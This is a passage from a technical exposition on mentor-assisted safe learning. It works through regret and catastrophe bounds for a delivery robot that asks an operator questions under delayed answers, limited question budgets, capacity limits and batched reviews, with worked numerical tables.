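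This is the same threshold as for waiting. The match reflects a trade-off, not just the published settings, because a larger $\varepsilon$ reduces waiting only by making mistakes more harmful. If $\varepsilon=T^{-a}$, sublinear waiting requires $D$ to grow more slowly than $T^{1-na}$, and a vanishing catastrophe bound requires $D$ to grow more slowly than $T^{a}$. The two limits are equal at $a=1/(n+1)$, so under this analysis no other choice of $\varepsilon$ allows a longer delay.

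The table evaluates both effects for a million steps, with $L$, $d$ and all constants set to one and logarithms left out.

| Dimension $n$ | Delay $D$ | Share of the run spent waiting | Catastrophe regret with prompt answers | Catastrophe regret with late answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 50 | 5% | 0.032 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 10 | 32% | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 50 | over 100% | 0.18 | 1.8 |

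The last row guarantees nothing. The bound on waiting is longer than the run, and the bound on a probability is above one.

BOLD's proof uses the peak number of outstanding questions rather than the average. With $n=1$ and $D=50$ the average is 1.6, but the peak over a million steps would be about ten, which makes the proved bound roughly four times the figure in the table. The gap between peak and average introduces only logarithmic terms, so it doesn't change the exponent of the threshold. Wrong proposals in unfamiliar states also trigger urgent questions, and late learning produces up to $Dd$ more of them. Each adds another $D$ steps of waiting. As long as $D$ is below the threshold and $d$ is fixed, this extra waiting is at most of the same order as the waiting already counted.

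### When waiting is slightly dangerous

A robot parked on a pavement is fairly safe, but a cyclist may still hit it. Suppose that each waiting step carries a risk $h$ of catastrophe beyond what the mentor's own action would carry in that state. Over $W$ waiting steps, the extra chance of catastrophe is at most $hW$, and this product has to go to zero:

$$h\,D\,T^{\,n/(n+1)}\to 0$$

In the table row with $n=1$ and $D=50$, the robot waits 50,000 steps. To keep the added risk below 1%, $h$ can be at most two in ten million. At ten steps a second, that is one catastrophe in about six days of uninterrupted waiting. A quiet pavement may well be that safe, but a live traffic lane is not.

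A fixed $h$ above zero, however small, eventually ruins the guarantee, because the total waiting time grows with the horizon. Keep $h$ at two in ten million and lengthen the run:

| Length of run | Steps spent waiting | Chance of a catastrophe while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 50,000 | 1% |
| $10^8$ | 500,000 | 10% |
| $10^{10}$ | 5,000,000 | 63% |

The bound on catastrophe falls as the run gets longer if the mentor is prompt, but with a slightly dangerous refuge it falls at first and then rises. The designer can't prevent this rise by adjusting $\varepsilon$, because of the same trade-off between waiting and mistakes. For longer runs, the robot needs either safer places to wait or a faster operator.

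The agent's risk counts toward regret only to the extent that it exceeds the mentor's. If a robot stands still at a busy corner and its operator's choice would have been just as risky, standing still adds nothing to the regret, even though the robot may be destroyed.

### When the situation changes during the wait

The robot at the tram line asks whether to cross when the next tram is 9.4 seconds away. The operator answers "cross", but the answer takes 50 steps, or five seconds, to arrive, and by then the tram is 4.4 seconds away. The robot's state has changed even though the robot stood still, because the state includes how far away the tram is.

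If the robot obeys the late answer, local generalization limits the damage only slightly. With the earlier value of $L$, 0.02 per second, crossing now could be 10 percentage points less safe than what the operator would choose now. In general, if the state moves by up to $v$ per step, each urgent question can add a loss of up to $LvD$. In the worst case, the robot would almost certainly be destroyed over a thousand such questions, each adding 10 percentage points of risk.

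The robot can make better use of the late answer by recording it for the state it asked about. "Cross" is still the right answer for a gap of 9.4 seconds, so the robot can record it under 9.4. At every step, it then repeats the usual test, checking whether the record contains a state near its current one with the action it proposes. If so, it acts. If not, it waits and asks again. As before, it loses survival probability only through wrong proposals in familiar states, so the catastrophe bound holds even though the state changes. However, waiting must be safe in every state the robot passes through, which is a much stronger requirement than one safe stop.

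This method produces duplicate queries when the mentor is late. With a prompt mentor, the limit on urgent questions holds because the first answer is on record before the robot reaches a similar state. With a late mentor, the robot is still waiting for that answer, so it sends a new question each time as the gap shrinks from 9.4 to 9.3 and 9.2 seconds.

The number of duplicates is limited. If we divide the state space into cells no wider than $\varepsilon$, then once an answer about a cell arrives, the robot can act whenever it correctly proposes that action there again. So for each cell and action, it asks with a correct proposal on at most $D$ steps. This adds up to about $D\,T^{n/(n+1)}$ questions and as many waiting steps, so the threshold on $D$ applies again. For $n=1$ and $D=50$, the operator of a single robot could face 50,000 urgent questions instead of 1,000.

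Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, describe the same problem in systems that ask an expert to label data, such as readings from factory machines. A system that ignores its unanswered questions keeps asking about the same region of the data, even though one answer would provide most of the information it needs. Their system predicted each missing label from the three nearest labelled examples, giving more weight to recent ones, and used the prediction until the real label arrived. This method was consistently more accurate than the best earlier one. On three of their data sets, requesting labels for a quarter of the items gave nearly the same accuracy as labelling all of them.

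The robot may use a predicted answer to decide whether to ask again, but it must still wait for the mentor's answer before deciding whether to cross. It can avoid most duplicate questions more simply, by not sending a question while one about a state within $\varepsilon$ is outstanding. Any two questions with correct proposals and the same answer then concern states more than $\varepsilon$ apart again, and the number of such questions returns to about $T^{n/(n+1)}$.

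A late answer weakens the guarantee of high reward more than the guarantee of survival. The comparison with the twin worked because the world didn't change while the robot waited. If the world does change, waiting can have permanent effects. A robot that waits safely outside a depot while the gate closes for good avoids an accident, but it may lose the reward from every later delivery. To keep the reward bound, the designer needs a waiting action that keeps the situation unchanged, or some other assurance that the robot can make up for what it missed.

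### When the right answer changes

An answer can also go out of date for the state it describes. If the tram company introduces faster trams, a gap of 9.4 seconds may no longer be safe. Castellani and colleagues point out that when conditions change, a label may be wrong by the time it arrives. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes. Without that assumption, the agent can rely on old entries in the record to take actions that the mentor would now forbid, and $L\varepsilon$ no longer limits the loss.

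Late answers also make such changes harder to detect. Castellani and colleagues tested a detector that looks for a rise in errors on newly labelled data. In the data set they report, it worked well only when the system requested labels for more than a quarter of the items and the delay was under 200 steps. They switched to a detector that monitors the inputs and needs no labels. Such a detector might pick up a change in how the trams look, but it would miss a new safety rule that applies to the old trams.

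### What each bound assumes

| Result | The waiting action | The state during the wait | The answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is at most ½, or $2^{-N}$ over $N$ junctions | Doesn't exist | Not applicable | Come after the robot has to commit, and concern only its current state |
| Waiting takes about $D\,T^{n/(n+1)}$ steps, with the same bound on catastrophe | Has no risk | Stays the same | Come within $D$ steps for urgent questions and at once for random ones |
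| Late learning adds about $Dd$ mistakes | Has no risk | Stays the same | Come within $D$ steps, with delays that don't depend on the robot's proposals |
| Waiting adds a risk of at most $hW$ | Has excess risk $h$ per step | Stays the same | Come within $D$ steps |
| The catastrophe bound holds in a moving state, but the reward bound may not | Has no risk in any state the robot passes through | May change | Come within $D$ steps and stay correct for the state they describe |

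The four positive results also assume everything the proof for a prompt mentor assumes, including perfect measurements of distance and a known set of candidate policies. They require every urgent question to be answered. If one message is lost, a robot in a frozen situation could wait until the end of its run unless it asks again. The results also don't limit how many questions the mentor handles at once. With a delay of 50 steps and no rule against duplicates, one robot can have 50 questions outstanding, and an operator with 20 robots could face 1,000.

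## What a limited number of questions costs

An operator who answers promptly may still have time for only a fixed number of questions. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second, or 100,000 in just under three hours, and its operator will answer 1,000 questions in that time. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) introduced a model for this situation, known as label-efficient prediction, where a label is the right answer for one step.

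### Tossing a coin to decide whether to ask

Let the robot have $N$ candidate policies, and suppose for now that every error is recoverable, with losses between 0 and 1 and regret again measured against the best single candidate in hindsight. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, found the best possible rate for a fixed number of questions. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* sets out their method. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and each step goes like this:

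1. The robot picks a candidate with probability proportional to its weight and takes the action that candidate recommends.
2. It tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $q=m/T$, where $m$ is the number of questions it expects to ask.
3. On heads, it asks the operator, works out the loss $\ell_i$ of every candidate $i$, and multiplies that candidate's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_i/q}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. On tails, it changes nothing.

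Dividing by $q$ makes up for the missing answers. The robot's estimate of a loss is $\ell_i/q$ on heads and zero on tails, so its average is

$$q\cdot\frac{\ell_i}{q}+(1-q)\cdot 0=\ell_i$$

A robot that can ask 1,000 questions in 100,000 steps flips a weighted coin at each step to decide whether to ask, and counts each answer 100 times when estimating its losses. The estimate is right on average whatever losses an opponent chooses, because the opponent can't predict the coin. If the robot asked on a fixed schedule, the opponent could make exactly those steps misleading.

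Unbiased estimates can still be noisy, and the regret bound shows what the noise costs. The proof follows the sum of all the weights:

1. At the end of the run, the sum is at least the weight of the best candidate, which is $e^{-\eta}$ raised to the power of its total estimated loss.
2. At each step, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least $\eta$ times the robot's own estimated loss, minus a correction of $\eta^2/2$ times the average squared estimate.
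3. A squared estimate is at most $1/q^2$ and is nonzero only with probability $q$, so it averages at most $1/q$.
4. Comparing the first two steps and dividing by $\eta$ bounds the regret by $\ln N/\eta+\eta T/(2q)$.

The best choice of $\eta$ makes the two terms equal, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}$$

No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The textbook proves that for some problems every learner with at most $m$ answers has regret of at least $0.0384\,T\sqrt{\log_2 N/m}$. The table gives both bounds for 16 candidates and 100,000 steps.

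| Answers $m$ | Regret is at most | Loss per step is at most | No learner can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,447 | 0.074 | 243 |
| 10,000 | 2,355 | 0.024 | 77 |

The lower bound is easiest to see with two actions. The opponent makes one of them right with probability $1/2 + 1/(4\sqrt m)$ at each step, which is 50.8% for $m = 1{,}000$ answers. After all its questions, the robot still has at least a 28% chance of favouring the worse action. Over $T$ steps, this leads to at least $0.14\,T/\sqrt m$ extra mistakes on average, or 443 when $T = 100{,}000$.

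The average loss per step depends on $m$, not on $T$, so a robot reaches sublinear regret even if its questions become extremely rare. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz showed that the number of questions only has to grow slightly faster than $\ln T$. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies how to choose among language models, and there too limited feedback multiplies regret by $\sqrt{T/m}$. Evenly spaced feedback is optimal in that setting, probably because each model's quality follows fixed parameters that an opponent can't change to exploit the schedule.

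These rates are much too weak for a catastrophe guarantee. Even with an answer at every step, the regret bound in the example is 745. The safety proof gets a better bound by assuming that one candidate is always right, and the textbook confirms that this assumption reduces regret to order $T/m$, up to logarithms. Plaut and colleagues use a random coin flip to decide whether to ask, a method they took from this line of work.

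### Answers in time to use

Here the operator's answer has so far served only for learning. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, let the learner see the best action for a step before it acts. If it gets feedback only when it asks, the best possible regret is of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{T}{\sqrt m},\ \frac{T^2}{m^2}\right\}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 3,162 for 1,000 questions and 100 for 10,000. The second term applies above about $T^{2/3}$ questions, here 2,154, and doubling the number of questions then cuts regret to a quarter.

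The improvement is larger than one might expect from the answered steps alone. On those steps the robot takes the best action for that moment, which can beat the best fixed policy, and the gain offsets some of its losses elsewhere. Russo and colleagues' algorithm stops asking when its budget runs out, which is harmless only because the losses in their model are bounded and additive.

An agent can also use one of its limited questions and then overrule the expert's answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies this case and bounds regret with separate terms for decisions made with and without an expert's answer. The terms for decisions made with an answer depend on how many questions the agent asks, not on the length of the run.

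### Asking only when the candidates disagree

A robot that flips a coin to decide whether to ask is as likely to ask in front of a shop window as at a tram line. If one candidate is always right, the robot can instead discard every candidate that an answer contradicts and ask only when the remaining ones disagree. Helmbold and Panizza don't count a mistake on a step where the learner asks, because it may be able to wait for the answer before acting. By that count, a robot that asks at every disagreement never makes a mistake, and it asks at most $N-1$ questions for $N$ candidates, or 15 for the 16 possible tram thresholds.

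When there are more candidates than questions, the robot cannot ask about every disagreement. If it asks about each one with probability $L/T$, where $L$ is now the question budget, it makes at most $(T-L)\log_2 N/L$ mistakes on average. For a million candidates and 1,000 questions in 100,000 steps, that is about 1,970. Helmbold and Panizza also show that if a learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates and has at most $N/3$ questions, an opponent can force it to make at least $2T/(9L)$ mistakes, which is about 22 in this example.

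It helps to ask more often when the vote is close. Suppose the robot has 16 candidates and accepts ten mistakes on average. Under Helmbold and Panizza's rule, it asks 29% of the time when the candidates split eight to eight, and 9% of the time when only one dissents. It can ask less often in the second case because an answer that contradicts the other 15 candidates teaches it so much.

Selective sampling applies the same idea to randomly drawn examples. In one version, a committee of models votes and the learner requests labels only where they disagree most. The error can then fall exponentially with the number of labels, much faster than with randomly chosen labels. But such a learner can skip uninformative examples without penalty, whereas the robot has to act in every state it meets. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) tests a rule of this kind for a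 learner that must predict at every step. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 steps, the learner collected far fewer labels than one that saw every label, and its regret was only slightly higher.

### Trading mistakes for questions

The strictest form of asking under uncertainty is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which the learner may abstain but must be right whenever it predicts. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, studied how many fewer abstentions the learner needs if it may make a few mistakes. Earlier work had shown that with $N$ candidates and $M$ mistakes allowed, about $(M+1)N^{1/(M+1)}$ abstentions are enough. For a million candidates, the number of abstentions drops from 999,999 with no mistakes to about 2,000 with one and 300 with two.

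Zhang and Chaudhuri's extended Littlestone dimension is the total number of mistakes and abstentions that an opponent can force on a learner allowed at most $M$ mistakes. It also yields the best deterministic strategy. When the remaining candidates disagree, the learner calculates how many more mistakes and abstentions an opponent could force after a wrong "cross", after a wrong "wait", and after an abstention, then picks the option with the smallest total. Once it has made $M$ mistakes, it abstains whenever the candidates disagree.

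For the 16 tram thresholds, this gives 15 questions with no mistakes allowed, 5 with one and 4 with two. Accepting one possible error lets the robot ask ten fewer questions, because it can follow a large majority of the candidates without asking. If that majority is wrong, few candidates remain. At a tram line, asking fewer questions is not worth the risk, since the one error may destroy the robot.

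If the threshold can be any number, an opponent can force endless abstentions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, therefore let an opponent insert any number of states among ordinary ones drawn at random. They count every mistake, but count abstentions only on ordinary states. They proved that even for a policy class with VC dimension 1, an opponent can force any learner into at least $T^{\alpha}/32$ mistakes or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ needless abstentions, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

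*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) matches this with an algorithm that makes on the order of $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ needless abstentions, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The opponent must fix its insertions in advance. Ignoring constants, over 100,000 steps with $d=1$, a learner can make about 316 of each, or 10 mistakes and 10,000 needless abstentions. If it knows the distribution of ordinary states, it can make at most 40 mistakes and an average of two needless abstentions.

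An operator can't use these figures as a question budget, because they leave out abstentions on inserted states, which would also take up the operator's time. The trade-off also holds if the learner never finds out the answer after abstaining, as when a mentor fails to respond. But the learner must see the right answer whenever it predicts, and the delivery robot sees it only if it asks.

### Too few questions for an arbitrary mentor

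All these learners depend on some limit on how complicated the right policy can be. Plaut and colleagues showed what happens without one. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret of any agent approaches 1. The mentor survives for certain and the agent almost surely doesn't, even if the agent knows every state in advance. Their construction goes like this:

1. States are random numbers between 0 and 1. Divide this range into $F$ equal sections.
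2. For each section, toss a fair coin to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action carries no risk.
3. Let the risk of the wrong action rise from zero at the edges of the section to $L/(2F)$ in the middle, where $L$ is again the constant of local generalization.

Both actions are harmless at the edges, so neighbouring sections can have opposite answers without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other. If the agent asks at most $g$ questions, at least $F-g$ sections contain no question. The agent has to guess in those sections, and on average it guesses wrong in half of them.

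The number of sections, $F$, can be neither too large nor too small. If $F=T$, even an agent that is always wrong survives with probability at least about $e^{-L/2}$, which is 61% for $L=1$. If $F$ is below $g$, the agent can ask once in every section. The proof uses $F=\sqrt{gT}$, which lies between $g$ and $T$. For a million steps, 1,000 questions and $L=1$, this gives about 31,600 sections. Each wrong guess then carries a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, but the risks add up, and the agent's chance of survival is only about 2%.

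The mentor's policy in this construction has a VC dimension of $F$, which grows without limit as the run gets longer. The result therefore doesn't contradict the safety proof, which assumes a fixed dimension.

The proof that local generalization is necessary uses a related construction. Suppose the mentor takes a different action in one of the 31,600 sections, and any departure from the mentor is fatal. An agent with 1,000 questions has about a 3% chance of finding that section. If it doesn't, it will almost certainly either take the usual action there or take a different action in the wrong section.

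### Averages, hard caps and hourly limits

Most of these bounds limit the average number of questions. A robot that asks whenever a coin with a 1% chance of heads lands heads will ask about 1,000 questions in 100,000 steps, but roughly half of all runs exceed 1,000. If the operator will answer at most 1,000, the robot can use a coin with a slightly lower chance of heads. The formula in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* shows that an average of 890 questions keeps the total within 1,000 in at least 99.75% of runs.

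The agent doesn't use a coin flip to decide whether to ask about an unfamiliar state, so the number of these questions is harder to control. Plaut and colleagues considered an agent whose expected number of questions is at most $g$ and that must stop asking at $\sqrt{gT}$. The chance that it needs more is at most $\sqrt{g/T}$, which goes to zero as the run gets longer, so a hard cap makes no difference in the limit. But with the one-dimensional settings for a million steps, the expected number of questions is about 31,600, the cap is about 178,000, and the chance of reaching it may be as high as 18%. This estimate uses only the average number of questions. Since coin flips decide most of them, a sharper analysis should allow a much lower cap.

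An hourly limit restricts when the robot may ask as well as how often. The textbook includes a version in which the total allowed rises over time, so the robot can save unused questions for later. An operator's free minutes can't be saved this way. Suppose a robot needs 1,000 urgent answers during a million-step run, which lasts 28 hours, and may ask 60 questions an hour. That allows more than 1,600 questions in total, but if the robot starts in a new district where its first 1,000 states are all unfamiliar, it will spend about 16 hours waiting. Each wait for the next hour's questions can last up to 36,000 steps, far more than the roughly 1,000 that the waiting analysis tolerates for a run of this length.

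### An empty budget in an unfamiliar state

A robot with a slow operator can wait for an answer, but waiting is useless once a robot has used up a hard budget of questions. If it is then in an unfamiliar state, it can follow its own prediction, which returns it to the problem of the two unmarked ramps, or it can stop for good and give up all further reward. The proof for the hard cap doesn't solve this problem and counts the case as a certain catastrophe.

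The robot therefore has to prepare before its questions run out. It can give up its random questions first and save some for unfamiliar states, which account for only about 1,000 questions in the one-dimensional example.

The robot can't go long without random questions, however, because its predictor stops improving and it may repeat the same wrong proposal at every remaining step. As in the safety proof, each repetition in a familiar state can add up to $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, driving 100 steps back to the depot adds at most 0.1, but continuing for 1,000 steps could add 1. When only the reserve is left, the robot should take a route it already knows back to the depot.

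A designer can also assign a penalty to each question. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent asks only when a cautious estimate of the advice's value exceeds the penalty. With a hard limit on questions, the penalty should include the value of a later question the agent can no longer ask. The paper examines this lost value only in experiments, and its theorem leaves it out.

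The cautious estimate ensures that the agent never pays more for advice than it is worth, so its only errors are failures to ask when it should. That is sensible when the worst outcome is a wasted fee. For a robot at a tram line, failing to ask is more dangerous than asking unnecessarily, so it should ask unless even a generous estimate of the answer's value is below the fee.

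## Limits on open questions, and review in batches

An operator may have time to answer every question but be able to keep only a few open at once. Suppose the operator's console shows at most two open questions per robot, and each answer takes 50 steps. Each question takes up a place on the console from the step when the robot asks it until the answer arrives, so a robot that asked at every step would need 51 places. With two places, it can ask at roughly one step in 25. The earlier bounds for recoverable errors assumed that the robot could keep any number of questions open.

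### A game with limited places

Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, turned this limit into a game. The robot has $K$ actions and capacity $C$, and an opponent fixes all the losses and delays in advance. Each step goes like this:

1. If delays are known, the robot learns how long feedback on this step will take.
2. The robot acts and incurs the loss.
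3. If it is tracking fewer than $C$ steps, it may start tracking this one.
4. Feedback arrives for tracked steps whose delay has run out, which frees their places. Feedback on an untracked step is lost for good.
5. If the rules allow dropping, the robot may stop tracking any step, but it can't resume later.

On the operator's console, tracking a step means keeping a question about it open, and dropping it means withdrawing the question. Delays are known if the console shows the waiting time.

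When every delay is $D$, Ryabchenko and colleagues found the best possible regret up to constant factors. With full information, where an answer reveals the loss of every action, it is

$$\sqrt{T(D+1)\log K}$$

This is the rate without any capacity limit, and a small constant capacity is enough to reach it. With bandit feedback, where an answer reveals only the loss of the action taken, it is

$$\sqrt{TK\left(1+\frac{D}{C}\right)+TD\log K}$$

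The capacity stops mattering once $K/C$ falls below $\log K$, so the robot needs about $K/\log K$ places, and never more than about $D$. It needs about three places if there are four ways round an obstacle, and about 22 if there are a hundred. The table evaluates the bandit formula for four actions, 10,000 steps and a delay of 50.

| Places $C$ | Regret, constants set to one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,316 |
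| 3 | 1,183 |
| 10 | 966 |
| 51 (every step tracked) | 879 |

### Why so few places are enough

The method behind these rates divides the run into blocks of $D/(C-1)$ steps, which is 50 steps when there is room for two open questions and the delay is 50. The robot repeats one action throughout each block and asks about one randomly chosen step in it. Each answer arrives before the robot asks its question two blocks later, so it never has more than two questions open.

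With full information, seeing only one answer per block does almost no harm beyond what the delay already causes. As with any constant delay, an opponent can reduce the run to the equivalent of about 200 large rounds, one per block, even if the robot sees every answer, so one answer per block is enough. If the losses vary within a block, the randomly chosen step still gives the right average.

Counting the possible answers explains why bandit feedback needs more places. Each answered question occupies a place for $D+1$ steps, so with $C$ places over $T$ steps the robot gets at most $CT/(D+1)$ answers, or 392 in the example with two places. The capacity limit therefore acts as a query budget of $m = CT/(D+1)$. With full information, this budget leads to regret of about $T\sqrt{\log K/m} = \sqrt{T(D+1)\log K/C}$, which never exceeds the regret from the delay. With bandit feedback, the regret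 is about $T\sqrt{K/m}$ because the answers have to be shared among $K$ actions, and this can be much larger than the regret from the delay.

### Three places per robot

The same block method limits how many questions an operator faces under the catastrophe guarantee. The following derivation is unpublished and assumes, as before, that the delivery robot has a safe waiting action that freezes its situation.

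The robot's random questions, which only correct its predictor, can follow the block schedule. With a delay of 50 steps, the robot runs two copies of the predictor, one for odd blocks of 50 steps and one for even blocks, and doesn't update a copy during its block. The mentor's answer arrives before that copy's next block. If the mentor's policy class has Littlestone dimension $d$, each copy makes at most $d$ mistakes on the steps the robot asks about. Each of these represents 50 mistakes in the whole run, so the total is at most $100d$.

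With $L=d=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound on catastrophe is 0.1, up from 0.082 when the robot timed its random questions by coin toss and could keep any number open. The robot also sends fewer random questions, 20,000 in a million steps instead of about 31,600.

Each robot needs a third place for an urgent question, which it uses while it waits. Twenty robots can then have at most 60 open questions between them, compared with up to 1,000 without a limit. A robot can drop a random question and lose only information, but if it drops an urgent one, it has to ask again or stay where it is.

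The schedule, unlike coin tosses, rules out another random question for the rest of a block once the robot has asked one. An opponent who could see this might save the difficult states until then. The calculation therefore requires that the environment not react to the robot's questions.

### When delays vary

If hard questions take the longest to answer, a robot that withdraws any question left open too long will learn only from easy ones. Ryabchenko and colleagues avoid this bias by giving each question a random time limit from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that the chance of waiting out a delay of $D$ is proportional to $1/(D+1)$. When an answer arrives, the robot divides the loss by that chance.

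For example, with 42 places at step one million, under the formula the robot waits out a 50-step delay about 1.4% of the time, and it counts each answer that took that long about 70 times. It therefore occasionally gets answers to even the slowest questions, and their extra weight makes up for the similar questions it dropped. If the robot knows the delays in advance, it can ask only when the random limit is long enough, so it doesn't need to drop any questions.

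A capacity of order $\log T$ with full information, or of order $K\log T/\log K$ with bandit feedback, is then enough to match the regret rates for unlimited capacity up to logarithmic factors. If delays are unknown but dropping is allowed, the regret also has a term roughly proportional to the longest possible delay, and the designer has to know an upper limit on that delay.

Unknown delays are much worse if the robot can't withdraw a question. One question that the operator never closes takes a place for the rest of the run, and the robot can't see this coming. The full-information bound becomes, up to constants,

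$$\left(\frac{T(D_{\text{tot}}+T)\log K}{C}\right)^{1/3}+\sqrt{(D_{\text{tot}}+T)\log K}$$

where $D_{\text{tot}}$ is the total delay. Suppose the robot has four actions, a million steps and an average delay of 50. It needs about 120 places before the first term drops to the size of the second, whereas $\log T$ is only 14. It also has to know $T$ and $D_{\text{tot}}$ beforehand. A simple "withdraw" button on the console could therefore be worth more than a hundred extra places.

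### Tuning a continuous setting

A robot may also have to tune a continuous setting, such as its speed. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) extends the game to this case. In this version, the robot finds out when each answer would have arrived, even for steps it isn't tracking.

If an answer tells the robot how the loss changes with speed, capacity of order $\log T$ again suffices for any pattern of delays, and two places suffice for a known constant delay. If it gives only a score, the limit has a lasting cost. Regret then contains a term of order $T^{3/4}$ even without delay, and limited capacity multiplies that term by

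$$\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{C}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the backlog at its peak, meaning the largest number of answers that would be outstanding if the robot tracked every step.

Simulations with a million steps and an average delay of 400 are consistent with this. The backlog peaked at about 467. With the first kind of feedback, a learner with room to track only 20 steps at a time did nearly as well as one that tracked everything. With scores alone, a learner with room for 160 still did worse than one that tracked everything. For scores, it also worked better to choose steps to track with the same probability regardless of delay, because very unequal weights amplify the noise in the scores.

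The bound for scores has another term, $\sqrt{T\sigma_{\max}}$, which applies the peak backlog to the whole run, however brief the peak. Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026), in *Beyond Peak Backlog*, replaced it with roughly $\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$, times a factor that grows very slowly with $\sigma_{\max}/C$. Suppose an operator answers the first 1,000 questions together at step 1,000, then answers promptly for the rest of a million-step run. With 20 places, this term falls from about 31,600 to 2,300. The $T^{3/4}$ term stays at about 84,000, so the total falls by only about a quarter.

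Xiang and colleagues also showed that the timing of a backlog can matter as much as its size. For losses that curve upward enough to give one clear best setting, they compared two runs with the same set of delays and the same peak backlog, which came at the start of one run and near the end of the other. Ignoring constants, a backlog of 31,600 steps in a million leads to regret of about 31,600 if it comes first and about 10,000 if it comes last, when the robot already has a good setting. They also proved that the capacity limit increases regret when feedback consists of scores. For a delay $D$ longer than $C$, no learner can avoid regret that grows like $\sqrt{TD/C}$.

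### Reviews at a few chosen times

An operator might go through everything at a few scheduled reviews instead of answering questions as they come. In clinical trials, for example, doctors treat a group of patients and study the results before deciding how to treat the next group. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, asked how much a learner loses if it sees results only at the end of each of $M$ batches.

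Suppose the delivery robot has two routes to a customer, and the average time lost on each stays the same throughout the run. In the first batch it uses both equally often. At each review the operator tests whether one is clearly better. If so, the robot uses that route from then on. Otherwise, it keeps splitting its trips. In the last batch it takes whichever route has the better average, since anything it learned by exploring would come too late to use.

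With well-chosen review times, regret scales as

$$T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

and Perchet and colleagues proved that no method with $M$ batches has a better rate, up to logarithmic factors. We can find the review times by balancing losses. After $t$ trips, noise can hide a difference of about $1/\sqrt{t}$ between the routes. If the robot picks the wrong one at a review at step $t$, it loses up to about $t'/\sqrt{t}$ by the next review at step $t'$. The first batch can cost about as much as its length. The best schedule makes all these losses equal. With four batches and a million steps, the reviews come at about steps 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000, followed by the end of the run, and each batch then risks a loss of about 1,600.

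| Batches $M$ | Reviews before the end, at steps | Regret when averages stay the same | Regret against an opponent, equal batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 707,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 and 139,000 | 2,700 | 577,000 |
| 4 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 | 1,600 | 500,000 |
| One per step | every step | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Three well-timed reviews during a million-step run bring the robot within a factor of two of continuous feedback. Evenly spaced reviews do much worse. With four equal batches, the robot would make 125,000 trips on the worse route before the first review. Perchet and colleagues found in simulations that five well-timed batches could beat a standard algorithm that used about 50.

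Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of actions. About $\log\log T$ batches are enough to achieve the best worst-case regret rate. If one action is clearly better, regret under continuous feedback grows only like $\log T$, and the robot needs about $\log T$ batches to match it. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) finds that using fewer batches multiplies regret by a factor of $T^{1/M}$, where $M$ is the number of batches. For a million steps, this factor is about 32 with four batches and 2.7 with 14.

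### When someone else sets the schedule

The last column of the table shows how much worse things get if the averages can change. An opponent can choose new losses for every batch, so what the robot learned in the last one may be worthless in the next. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, showed that regret then scales with

$$\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2+\dots+b_M^2}$$

where $b_j$ is the length of batch $j$. This is smallest for equal batches, when it equals $T/\sqrt{M}$. To bring it down to 10,000 over a million steps, the operator would have to review every 100 steps. The long final batch that suits a steady world is especially harmful here. With the schedule for four batches in the table, the figure rises from 500,000 to about 692,000.

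In Qiao and Wu's setting, the environment sets the review times, as an operator's rota might, and the robot doesn't need to know them in advance. If the averages stay the same, the difficulty depends on the length of each batch relative to everything before it. Reviews at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, about 20 in a million steps, keep regret close to what it would be with continuous feedback.

### Few changes of policy

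A robot with a fixed policy can still react to its surroundings between reviews, because a policy specifies an action for every state. *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024) studies learning problems where no simple formula relates the situation to the best action. In that setting too, a nearly constant number of policy updates is enough to achieve the best rate, up to logarithmic factors.

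In reinforcement learning, actions also affect later states, so the agent has more to learn before it can settle on a policy. One common rule changes the policy only when the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 such counts, and none can double more than about 20 times in a million steps. The policy therefore changes at most about 8,000 times, or on fewer than 1% of steps. The standard guarantee for this rule assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments where catastrophes are possible.

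### What happens between reviews

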